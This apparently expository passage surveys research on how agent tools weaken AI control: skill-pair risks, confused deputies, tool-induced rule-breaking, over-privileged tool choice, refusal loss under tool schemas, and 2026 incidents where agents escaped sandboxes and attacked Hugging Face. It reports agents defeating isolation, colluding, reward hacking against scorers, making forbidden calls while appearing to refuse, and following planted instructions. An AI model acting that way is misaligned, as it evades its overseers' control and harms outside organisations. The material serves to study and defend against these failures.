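In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often such combinations occur in practice. They studied "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend a programming agent. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub, 651 passed an individual check, and these form 211,575 pairs. An automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together matched at least one of ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and connecting to outside computers.

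Most of the flags were false alarms. The scanner looks for telltale words and code, so a skill can trigger it by mentioning files in its documentation. A human reviewer, helped by two language models, checked 200 of the flagged matches. After weighting for how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% were real risks, with a plausible range from 11% to 27%. If the same share applies to whole pairs, about 4% of all pairs carry a real risk, or more than 8,000 in one registry. The combination of file reading and outside connections, which is close to the staff-records example, appeared in 72% of the flagged pairs. However, only 2 of the 20 cases of this combination that the reviewer checked were real risks.

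These results are evidence against approving skills one at a time, since every risky pair in the study consists of two skills that had each passed. They are also evidence against banning every suspicious-looking pair, because about four-fifths of those bans would be unnecessary. The scanner can narrow the search, but someone still has to check what the two tools would do together in the particular system.

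### Earlier versions of the problem

Computer scientists faced similar problems long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program leaked none of that data. Lampson observed that wrong answers are evidence that a program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

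Total isolation, in which the program never calls another program, would solve the problem. Lampson rejected this as impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. His alternative was to require that any program a confined program calls be either trustworthy or confined too. For an agent, this means that sandboxing the model is not enough, because the email service, the package installer and the release pipeline must each meet the same requirement.

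Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The same doubt applies to identifying every rule a reach calculation needs, and modern systems are far more complex than the ones Lampson had in mind.

Least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI agents, goes back to the same period. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included it among their principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a short modern summary, lists it alongside complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access to every object. An agent's harness is a natural place to make these checks, at least for actions that pass through it.

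In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder use "domain" for the things that a person or program can currently access directly, and "propagation" for when someone who has access authorises somebody else. Reach includes the domain and anything that becomes accessible through propagation or any other way in which one action makes another possible.

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, a program that translates source code, could save debugging information to a file the user chose. As *25 Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture notes, explains, the compiler also had permission from the administrator to update the company's billing records. A user who had no access to those records named them as the place to save the debugging information, and the compiler overwrote them. The compiler was not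 malicious, and the system's access check passed because the compiler used the administrator's permission to carry out the user's request.

An agent is a deputy of this kind whenever it acts for people who have fewer permissions than it does. Anyone who can file a ticket can ask the maintenance agent to use its administrator account. Goel gives the example of a company assistant with access to all internal code. An employee could ask it for files that the employee has no permission to open. The people an agent serves therefore also matter when assessing its reach, because they can gain access through it.

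### Permissions spread over several agents

Least privilege does not prevent every dangerous combination of permissions, because a job may require both. It can also miss combinations in which the permissions belong to different agents. Suppose the office adds an agent that decides whether to approve unlisted software but can't install anything. The maintenance agent can't approve anything, so each agent has only the permissions its job needs. But the approval agent bases its decisions on notes that the maintenance agent writes, so the maintenance agent can influence the decisions on its own requests.

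*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for finding such arrangements. It starts with a diagram of a company's agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can message each other directly. Parisel treats messaging as influence in both directions, because an agent that receives a task also sends back a result.

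To leave out trivial connections, the company keeps only the arrows that score above a threshold. The score measures how far apart in the organisation the two agents' resources are. For two different resources, the distance is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is how deep in the organisation chart one finds the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example F is 1.75 for the pairs that matter. Two teams within Finance are about 0.05 apart, Finance and Engineering are 0.22 apart, and two divisions with nothing above them but the company itself are 0.88 apart.

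An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. The company satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy covers a greater distance than the company's chosen limit.
- Someone has explicitly authorised every arrow in the diagram.
- No agent can influence the agent that approves its access, or approve access for an agent that it influences, and no chain of influence joins parts of the business that policy keeps separate.

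Parisel's example includes a pair much like the two in the office. One agent submits evidence for a release, and another reads it and decides whether the release goes ahead. Their connection scores 0.22, well under the limit of 0.5, and the company has authorised it. The pair still fails because the agent seeking the release can influence the decision, a problem that a review of either agent alone would have missed.

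The method flags cases broadly because it treats influence over an agent as full use of that agent's permissions and does not represent the order of events. It can also miss important differences, since its distance measure does not distinguish reading a record from deleting it. Parisel therefore presents a positive result as a reason to review the arrangement, not as proof that harm would follow. The example company is invented, and Parisel leaves measuring the screening's precision to later work.

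### The argument, premise by premise

With these ideas in place, the argument that tools can undermine control has four premises:

1. People design and test safety measures for a known set of actions.
2. A new tool can add effects outside that set.
3. A model may bring about one of those effects, by its own choice or because someone misleads it.
4. Nothing else stops it.

If all of these hold and the effect is unacceptable, the tool has opened a route around the safety measures. The conclusion follows easily, so the strength of the argument depends on its premises.

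Some safety measures cover actions their designers didn't have in mind. The office's email check doesn't, but a network that blocks every connection except those on a short list also blocks services nobody has thought of. A model trained not to expose addresses by email may well avoid exposing them by link. However, adding a tool often means making an exception to the broad rules. The file-sharing tool can't work until an administrator lets it connect to the file-sharing service, so adding it loosens the office's strictest network rule for the service the tool uses.

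The staff-records case is enough to show that a tool can add new effects, but it does not show whether tools usually add dangerous ones. A tool that returns today's date adds almost nothing to what an agent can do. In the registry that Wang and colleagues studied, perhaps one pair of skills in twenty-five was risky. An agent with ten skills has 45 pairs, so if someone picked the ten at random from those that passed, the agent would have about two risky pairs on average. Real users do not pick at random, and a sensible selection could contain more or fewer risky pairs.

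The premise about the model's behaviour is only that the model may take the new route, so one example is again enough. Goel's small experiment with a GPT-5.1 agent provides several. In nine runs out of ten, the agent followed instructions that someone else had planted in its files. In another task, which required only reading and writing files, it used the more powerful shell in four runs out of ten, although nobody had misled it. In Wang and colleagues' 27 trials with Claude models, by contrast, planted instructions led to no harmful tool requests. None of these figures is a general rate, but to deny the premise a developer would have to show that the model never takes the route. That is a strong claim about the model's alignment, and the incidents of 2026 make it even harder to support.

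The last premise is the most likely to fail in a well-run system. The harness might hold every new link until a person approves it, the file-sharing service might refuse viewers from outside the office, or a monitor might pause the run. Wang and colleagues assume an agent that can freely use all its skills in one session, and they point out that isolation, network limits and confirmation prompts would reduce the risk. Other safety measures might therefore close the openings they count. The office still has to identify a safety measure that covers the new route, because the email check doesn't.

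### Objections

One objection is that tools are not the source of the problem, because a model that only writes text can already persuade people to act. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. The system can do very little at first, but it might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, which could make its reach dangerously large.

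This is a good reason not to treat a model without tools as safe by default, but tools still make a difference. When a model acts through a person, the person may refuse, ask a colleague or simply forget. A tool removes that step and works the same way every time. The office should judge a new tool by how much it extends the agent's reach, which is already greater than zero without the tool. The objection gets stronger as models become more persuasive, because the person then provides less protection.

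Defenders of tools can also point out that tool calls are easier to supervise than prose. The harness can check an email's recipient against a list, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a paragraph is manipulative. Goel recommends logging every tool call so that people can reconstruct what went wrong. Narrow tools do have this advantage, and moving a task from free text to one of them can make an agent easier to control.

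The advantage is smaller where permissions combine. Goel notes that tools can create a risk together even when each call is safe on its own, so a check applied to one call at a time may allow every step of a leak. A log would contain the whole sequence, but someone has to read it and look for the combination, usually before the information is sent. Logs can also be incomplete. When an agent starts a release pipeline, the harness records only that request, because the pipeline runs elsewhere. The log of a shell command may not list everything the command changed.

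A further objection is that a new tool can reduce risk by replacing a broader one. If the maintenance agent used to have a shell and now has only a tool for installing approved packages, it can do much less than before. This is correct and consistent with the reach calculation, since swapping one permission for another can shrink an agent's reach even though adding a permission never does. But the new tool makes the agent safer only if the office takes the shell away. Goel's agent used a shell for tasks that simple file tools could have handled, which suggests that offering a narrow alternative is not enough.

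A narrow tool can also have more authority than it appears to. Goel observes that tools often inherit the credentials and network access of the environment they run in. A tool that needs only one folder might run under an account that can open every folder in the company. Whether the agent can use the extra access depends on how carefully the tool checks the agent's requests.

The most serious objection is that an agent could have a dangerous combination of permissions for years and never use it. Evidence from Wang and colleagues points this way. They made the same harmful request to six models and changed only which skills the models' instructions described. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 of 18 with a pair that the scanner had flagged as dangerous. The flagged pair did not make the models more willing to agree. Because the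 models could only write replies, the test measured only their willingness.

The objection is right about what causes harm, but an office that acted on it would be relying on something it knows little about. In another test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 made all the harmful tool requests in all nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. If the office switched from Sonnet to Haiku, it would keep the same tools, credentials and settings but lose its only protection, the model's refusal. The office could reasonably accept that risk for an agent that can do little damage, but the arrangement would not count as control.

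### Checking a particular tool

The argument proves that a new tool can open a route around existing safety measures, so an office has to check each configuration for one. It does not prove that every tool raises the risk. If the file-sharing tool's links open only for staff accounts, the agent gains a new way to send installation guides but no new way to reach an outsider, provided that no colleague or other agent passes the files on. If the links are public but the agent can no longer read tickets, it can send files outside the office but has no home addresses to send. The risk returns if someone later restores its access to tickets, perhaps months after the file-sharing tool passed its review. That change adds no new tool, and the person who approves it may not know that the links exist.

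## Experiments on whether tools weaken a model's own restraint

A new tool extends what an agent can reach, and it might also make the model more willing to do something it shouldn't. The model's restraint would then weaken just as the office that added the tool came to depend more on that restraint. This is plausible because developers have mostly trained and tested models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, and a model that has learned to write a refusal may not have learned to avoid harmful tool calls.

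Some researchers test whether a model refuses harmful requests as often with tools as without them. Others give the model a legitimate task and check whether it breaks a rule to finish it. The second kind of test is more relevant to control because nobody asked the model to break the rule, but breaking a rule to finish a task is still very different from working against the model's developers.

### The same requests with and without a payment tool

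*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two models on the same requests, with and without tools to carry them out. The tests took place in a simulated bank whose rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to stay under the limit. In one condition, the model could only reply in text. In two others, it also had a tool for making transfers and a tool for writing to a log file.

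A program generated 250 requests, 50 of each of five types: plain requests, and requests that called the transfer an internal adjustment, required arithmetic first, claimed administrative authority or described an emergency. The experiment ran each request under all three conditions on Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two models that anyone can download, for a total of 1,500 runs. In the table below, the text columns show how often a model gave advice that broke the rules, and the tool columns show how often it attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

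| Type of request | Llama, text | Llama, tools | Mistral, text | Mistral, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly in text, but their results show that Mistral sometimes recommended breaking the rules. With tools, the average violation rate across the five types rose from 0% to 57% for Llama and from about 8% to 35% for Mistral. Mistral's rate did not rise on plain requests or emergencies.

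Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the increase. In one example, the model was asked to move $2,000. Without tools, it replied that this exceeded the limit. With the transfer tool, it said it would make two transactions, then transferred $1,000 twice.

The comparison favors the text-only condition, though, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer and can only go wrong by giving bad advice. A stricter test would have asked it to write out the transfer it would make. The percentages are also a poor guide to everyday use, because the experiment covered one task and two models that were already old in early 2026, and Yu and colleagues designed the requests as stress tests. The results do show that a model can follow a rule consistently in conversation and break it often when it has a tool.

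### Attempts that blocking hides

In one of the two conditions with tools, the simulated bank recorded forbidden transfers and let them through; in the other, it blocked them. This allowed Yu and colleagues to separate attempted violations, which are forbidden actions the model requests, from realised violations, which take effect. If a system blocks every forbidden action, evaluators who count only realised violations can't tell a model that always attempts them from one that never does.

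Actual restrictions sometimes fail, so the chance of harm in a run is

P(realised) = P(attempted) × P(restriction fails | attempted).

Suppose a restriction fails 1% of the time. A model that attempts a violation in 82% of runs, as Llama did on the arithmetic requests, causes harm in about 0.8% of runs, while one that attempts a violation in 1% of runs causes harm in 0.01%. A test of 50 runs would probably record no harm from either model. If the office adds a tool that the restriction doesn't cover, the rate of harm rises to 82% for the first model and 1% for the second.

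Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference between attempted and completed violations with figures that are hard to interpret. They report that on the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, and conclude that enforcement stopped about half. However, the 41% comes from the condition in which the bank blocked nothing. The gap may come from the choice of denominator. If 41 of the 50 runs in that condition ended in a violation, the rate there was also 82%, and dividing by all 100 runs with tools would give 41%. The case for counting attempts doesn't depend on this figure.

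Blocking forbidden tool calls might also teach a model to stop attempting them. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this effect in six of the most capable models at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their simulated users mostly asked for data that the agent should not retrieve, such as patient records. When the harness blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal details from results, such details appeared in the models' replies 6 to 31 percentage points less often. The share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call did not detectably change.

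This is weak evidence that blocking doesn't deter models, because a model discovered the blocking only when the harness denied a call, and by then the run already counted as containing a forbidden attempt. Measuring what models did after the first denial would be more informative. Cartagena and Teixeira report preliminary observations that some models stopped at that point and others tried again.

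An agent's final reply can also conceal attempts to make forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then declined the request in its final reply, even though the instructions stressed safety. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made such a call in 79% of the runs in which it declined. In some of these runs, the model may have looked at the data and then decided to withhold it, which is better than passing it on. But a monitor that reads only the final reply would count them all as refusals.

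In one run, Claude recognised that a request was an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help get around security, but then tried to read four sets of credentials, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The harness blocked the calls. A human employee might reasonably think the same way about a well-run computer system. But if a model holds back less because it expects a restriction to catch its mistakes, alignment and control can fail together, as they can when training teaches concealment.

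### How tool descriptions affect refusal

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of an agent's input make a model less likely to refuse. They gave the same harmful requests in two formats to Llama 3.1-8B, a smaller relative of the model in the banking experiment. The model refused 58% of them in the chatbot format and 3% in the agent format, which added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and descriptions of the tools.

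To find the cause, they examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Earlier research had found that refusal is associated with a particular direction in these numbers. Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests and had another model rewrite each into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. They used 70% of the pairs to find the direction and kept the rest for testing. If h is the list of activations at the end of an input, the refusal direction r is

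r = (average h for harmful requests) − (average h for harmless requests),

and the refusal score of a new request is

s = h · r / ‖r‖.

The score measures how far the activations for that request point along the refusal direction. Dividing by ‖r‖ keeps the length of r from affecting the score.

If the score is useful, harmful requests should get higher scores than harmless ones. AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

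Pan and colleagues kept the direction they had found in the chatbot format and added the parts of the agent format one at a time. They also tested two altered versions of the tool descriptions, which developers normally write in a schema, a structured format with nested fields, brackets and type labels. One version put the same information into plain text. The other kept the structure but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones.

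| Input to the model | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot format | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With tool-use instructions as well | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool descriptions as well | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Tool descriptions with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

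Adding the tool descriptions caused the largest drop in separation in every model. For Llama, separation fell from 0.927 in the chatbot format to 0.740 in the full agent format, and most of that fall came at the last step, when the descriptions were added. A chatbot input of about the same length still scored 0.916, so length was not the main reason. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised Llama's score to 0.885, close to its value before they were added, whereas removing their meaning made little difference. The structured format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate this format with taking action.

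A change in the score could accompany the loss of refusals without causing it, so the researchers intervened on Llama's activations. They calculated the average shift in activations that the structured format produced for harmful requests, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model wrote its response. A moderate correction raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. Doubling the correction cut harmful calls to 2.5%, but only because it made 77.5% of the outputs unusable. The moderate result is good evidence that the shift contributes to harmful calls in this model.

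Other work suggests that reduced activity along the refusal direction is only part of the explanation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five downloadable models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. The model with the 10% rate rarely used tools, but every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. Activity along the refusal direction fell in four of the five models. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in most models, largely by stopping them from using any tool.

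Gupta and colleagues also found that a written safety reminder made a large difference to some models. It reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Unlike the chat requests, those in the tool format named particular tools, and that alone may have encouraged the models to act.

### Judging the request before acting on it

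Pan and colleagues used their finding to build a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the request with the tool descriptions in plain text and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If so, the harness withholds the tools and the model writes a refusal. Otherwise, the request goes to the ordinary agent with the tool descriptions in their structured format.

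They tried this on four models with AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks and 176 similar harmless ones. The average refusal rate on the harmful tasks rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. In a separate test with instructions planted in material the agent retrieved, the attacks' success rate fell from 25.6% to 2.5%.

Overall accuracy on AgentHarm rose from 60.9% to 79.6%, but these figures imply that correct handling of harmless tasks, which made up half of the total, fell from about 98% to 89%. At that rate, the maintenance agent could mishandle one ordinary ticket in nine. The benefit of plain text also varied by model. A version of the safeguard that kept the structured descriptions refused 45.0% of harmful tasks on average, well below SafeKeep, but with GPT-5.4-mini it refused 66.4%, compared with 57.4% for SafeKeep.

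SafeKeep relies on the model's own judgement, so it helps against harmful users but offers little protection from a model that wants the harmful outcome. It could support an alignment claim about the maintenance agent, but not a control claim.

### More power than the task needs

A model can also weaken an office's protection without anyone asking for harm, by choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs. Goel's agent did this when it used a shell for simple file tasks. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this tendency on a larger scale, with 544 simulated scenarios and eleven models. Each scenario offered three tools with modest access and three with more, and any of the six could complete the task. For instance, an agent answering a question about a calendar might have one tool that reads the calendar and another that can also open emails and files.

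The test also made the modest tools fail temporarily, with problems such as connection errors that more access would not fix. The model had up to five turns, and it counted as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones. The rate of over-privileged use ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B to below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%.

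Tool failures had a large effect on GPT-5.2's choices. It chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but chose one in 13 more after one modest tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. More than 90% of its over-privileged choices therefore came after a failure, so a test in which every tool worked would have missed them.

It is debatable how bad this behaviour is. The agent had permission to use all six tools, and an employee whose first two attempts had failed might also use the administrator's account. None of the choices caused harm in itself, but they matter because a mistake or a planted instruction can do more damage through a powerful tool, and because an office's staff may have assumed the agent would use such a tool only when necessary.

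A model may choose an over-privileged tool because it doesn't know which tools are powerful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and stated each tool's level of access in its description. This reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, however, the information mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until all the less powerful ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least access necessary worked better, but even the best configuration completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

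### Permissions that a model assumes

A file tool might accept a setting missing from its description, such as one that deletes files, and a model could guess that the setting exists. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested sixteen models with six invented tools, five of which had risky hidden settings. The requests called for something the documented settings did not offer.

The models used a risky hidden setting in 6 of 768 cases (0.78%). This is reassuring, especially since half of the cases included instructions to try their best with the tool even if the task required an undocumented ability. None of the eight commercial models guessed a hidden setting under those instructions.

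However, Alam and colleagues classed 66% of the models' written responses as claiming or implying privileges that the model did not have. In one, the model said that its code would run outside the sandbox, although nothing in the call it made would have caused this. Stricter instructions did not reduce such claims.

That 66% probably overestimates unsafe intent. A keyword search followed by a language model identified the claims, flagging all 128 responses involving the code-running tool. Refusals were common in the study, so the method may have counted some responses that mentioned a privilege while declining it. The tools also had no working software behind them. Such claims are still a reason for a monitor to check what an agent actually did, as was the flight-booking agent's report of a reservation.

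### Dangerous tools under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous abilities they may not yet have. It simulated these abilities as tools for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources. In each of 979 scenarios, the model had a legitimate task, a safe tool and a harmful tool. The instructions named the harmful tool, forbade the model to use it and described the damage it would do.

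Every correct call to the safe tool returned an error and an explanation that the model was not at fault. The model then received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as an approaching deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace it. The run ended when the model used the harmful tool or the messages ran out. Each scenario came in six versions with different kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests.

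Without pressure messages, the twelve models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. With pressure messages, the average was 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in the banking experiment, the models could state the rule they broke. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, they answered "no" over 99% of the time.

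The tools' names also mattered. When the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, the average under pressure rose to 64.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the instructions still identified the tool and described its consequences. Some of the models' restraint evidently depended on alarming words, which is a problem because developers tend to give their tools neutral names.

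The test is most informative about the direction of the effect, since pressure increased harmful choices in all twelve models. The percentages do not estimate how often a deployed agent would do something dangerous, because a run could last 156 interactions and a single harmful call at any point counted. The model also had no way to finish the task safely, although it could give up, and some models did so often. Real work usually offers other options, such as asking a colleague.

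### Evidence about current frontier models

Most of these experiments used small models or models that developers have since replaced. To get convincing evidence about a current frontier model (one of the most capable available), researchers would need to test it in the harness its users have, with the tools on and off and everything else unchanged. The tests would need to include harmless tasks, because a model that does nothing will never break a rule, and long runs in which nobody asks for harm. Researchers would also need to record what the model attempts as well as the effects of its actions.

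No experiment described here meets all of these conditions, but several meet some. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. It used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude did better mainly because it avoided using tools. But not using tools is often the right response to a request for private data, so the result could reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to use tools.

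*SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, helps distinguish these explanations by pairing each harmful task with a matching harmless one. The five proprietary models carried out the harmful action far less often than the others, but three of them did so partly by not acting, and completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless tasks. Results from the harmful tasks alone would have overstated how well those three models distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones.

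*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether newer models do better. It tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. A request counted as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. In the worst harness, GPT-5.2's failure rate for openly harmful requests rose from 2% to 72%. The rate rose by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four, showed no increase in any of the five harnesses.

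This suggests that developers can make refusals carry over to agents, at least for plainly harmful requests. GPT-6-Luna still did worse in the harnesses when users disguised or reworked their requests. The study also can't show how much of any change came from tools, because each harness also changed the instructions, the context and the number of steps. A low failure rate can also reflect technical errors rather than refusals.

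Newer models may therefore have closed much of the gap between chat and tool use for openly harmful requests, but this is weak evidence about whether they break rules when nobody asks them to. PropensityBench found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its tendency to use harmful tools, but it tested only twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, which is too few to be conclusive. Unprompted rule-breaking is also harder to study in a laboratory, because researchers have to guess which situations would provoke it. Developers can now recreate situations from real incidents and test newer models in them.

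## What counts as circumvention, tested on the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack anything but practice targets. Only OpenAI's agents escaped, in the sense of defeating the isolation around them. The agents in Anthropic's tests used an internet connection left open by mistake, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

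Circumvention means defeating a safety measure that is in force. Using access left open by mistake is not circumvention, even if it does more damage. If an AI system defeats a working sandbox, the operator needs a stronger one. But if the system got out through a connection the operator forgot to close, the operator still doesn't know whether the sandbox would have held.

### Four questions

Four questions help to sort such cases:

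1. Was a restriction in force at the time?
2. Could the model tell where the limit was?
3. Did its action defeat the restriction, or use access left open?
4. What was the model trying to achieve?

An action is circumvention if it defeated a restriction that was in force. This is true whatever the model could tell or was trying to achieve, though both affect what people should conclude about the model. Suppose the maintenance agent is tidying up old files and deletes the settings for the office's email check, so the check stops working. The agent has circumvented a restriction without realising it. The office has to repair the check but has little reason to suspect the agent's motives.

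The same questions apply to monitoring, which an agent can defeat by hiding what it does. Evaluators also have to ask them separately for each boundary an agent crosses, because an agent can leave its sandbox through an open connection and then break into someone else's system.

### An unlocked door and a false statement

Suppose an employee goes to get a cable from a storeroom that is normally locked and finds it unlocked. Walking in doesn't circumvent the lock, even if a sign on the door reads "managers only" and the employee breaks a rule by entering. Picking the lock would be circumvention, and so would forcing a locked cabinet inside the room, however the employee got in.

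Whether an agent disobeys by going online depends a lot on the wording of its instructions. "You have no internet access" describes the agent's situation. If the connection turns out to work, the agent has to work out why the description is false. Somebody may have made a mistake, or the websites it can reach may be part of a simulation. An agent that goes online in this case may be making an honest error. "Do not use the internet" is a prohibition that applies whether or not the connection works, so an agent that goes online after reading it is disobeying.

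Neither sentence is a technical limit, so going online through an open connection is not circumvention in either case. But the description suggests that whoever wrote it expected the agent to have no contact with the outside world. The agent's excuse therefore gets weaker as evidence accumulates that the systems it is reaching are real.

### Cases that are easy to confuse

Several kinds of failure can look like circumvention from the outside. The maintenance agent could be involved in any of these:

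| What happens | Kind of case |
|---|---|
| An administrator forgets to switch on the email check, and the agent writes to an outsider. | Misconfiguration |
| The agent confuses two approved recipients who have the same name. | Honest error |
| An employee tells the agent to send colleagues' addresses to a friend. | Misuse by a person |
| A supplier's document contains text telling the agent to send the addresses. | Instructions planted by an outsider |
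| The office judges the agent by how many tickets it closes, so it closes them without fixing anything. | Reward hacking |
| The agent changes the list of approved recipients so that the check lets its email through. | Circumvention |

A case can belong to more than one of these kinds. An employee could tell the agent to change the list, which would be both misuse and circumvention. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Some reward hacks don't involve a safety measure, as when the agent closes tickets early, but a model can also defeat a safety measure to get a better score.

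### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes with no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. They escaped through a service that OpenAI had allowed only for installing software packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

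This was circumvention. The isolation was in force, and OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. They also defeated Hugging Face's security.

The agents could tell that they had gone too far. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research's chief scientist examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In the sample of records checked for this, agents often wrote that they were acting outside the task, and none concluded that the attack was part of it. A few refused to join, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A search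 of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried.

OpenAI named four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident, including reward hacking. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the test environment, and these attempts had become more common during the run.

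Another was persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

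The figure fits OpenAI's explanation that agents turned to riskier methods when they were stuck. Part of the gap may exist simply because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find a message board. The figure also doesn't mean that all 198 tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, as Wijk and colleagues note, but they do not say how many of those targets are among the 198.

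The unauthorised communication let agents combine work from separate runs and achieve things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent could not have done alone. OpenAI believes this behaviour developed from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

Agents also adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not interfere with Hugging Face's real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. This resembles an attack with planted instructions, except that they came from another OpenAI agent.

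### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI says that agents looking for solutions online were a primary cause of the incident. Küsters's *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* likewise describes an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were more interested in the automated scorer that would mark their work. Many already had a way to work out the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they hoped to learn how to fool it.

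The evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An automated analysis classified about 60% of them as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

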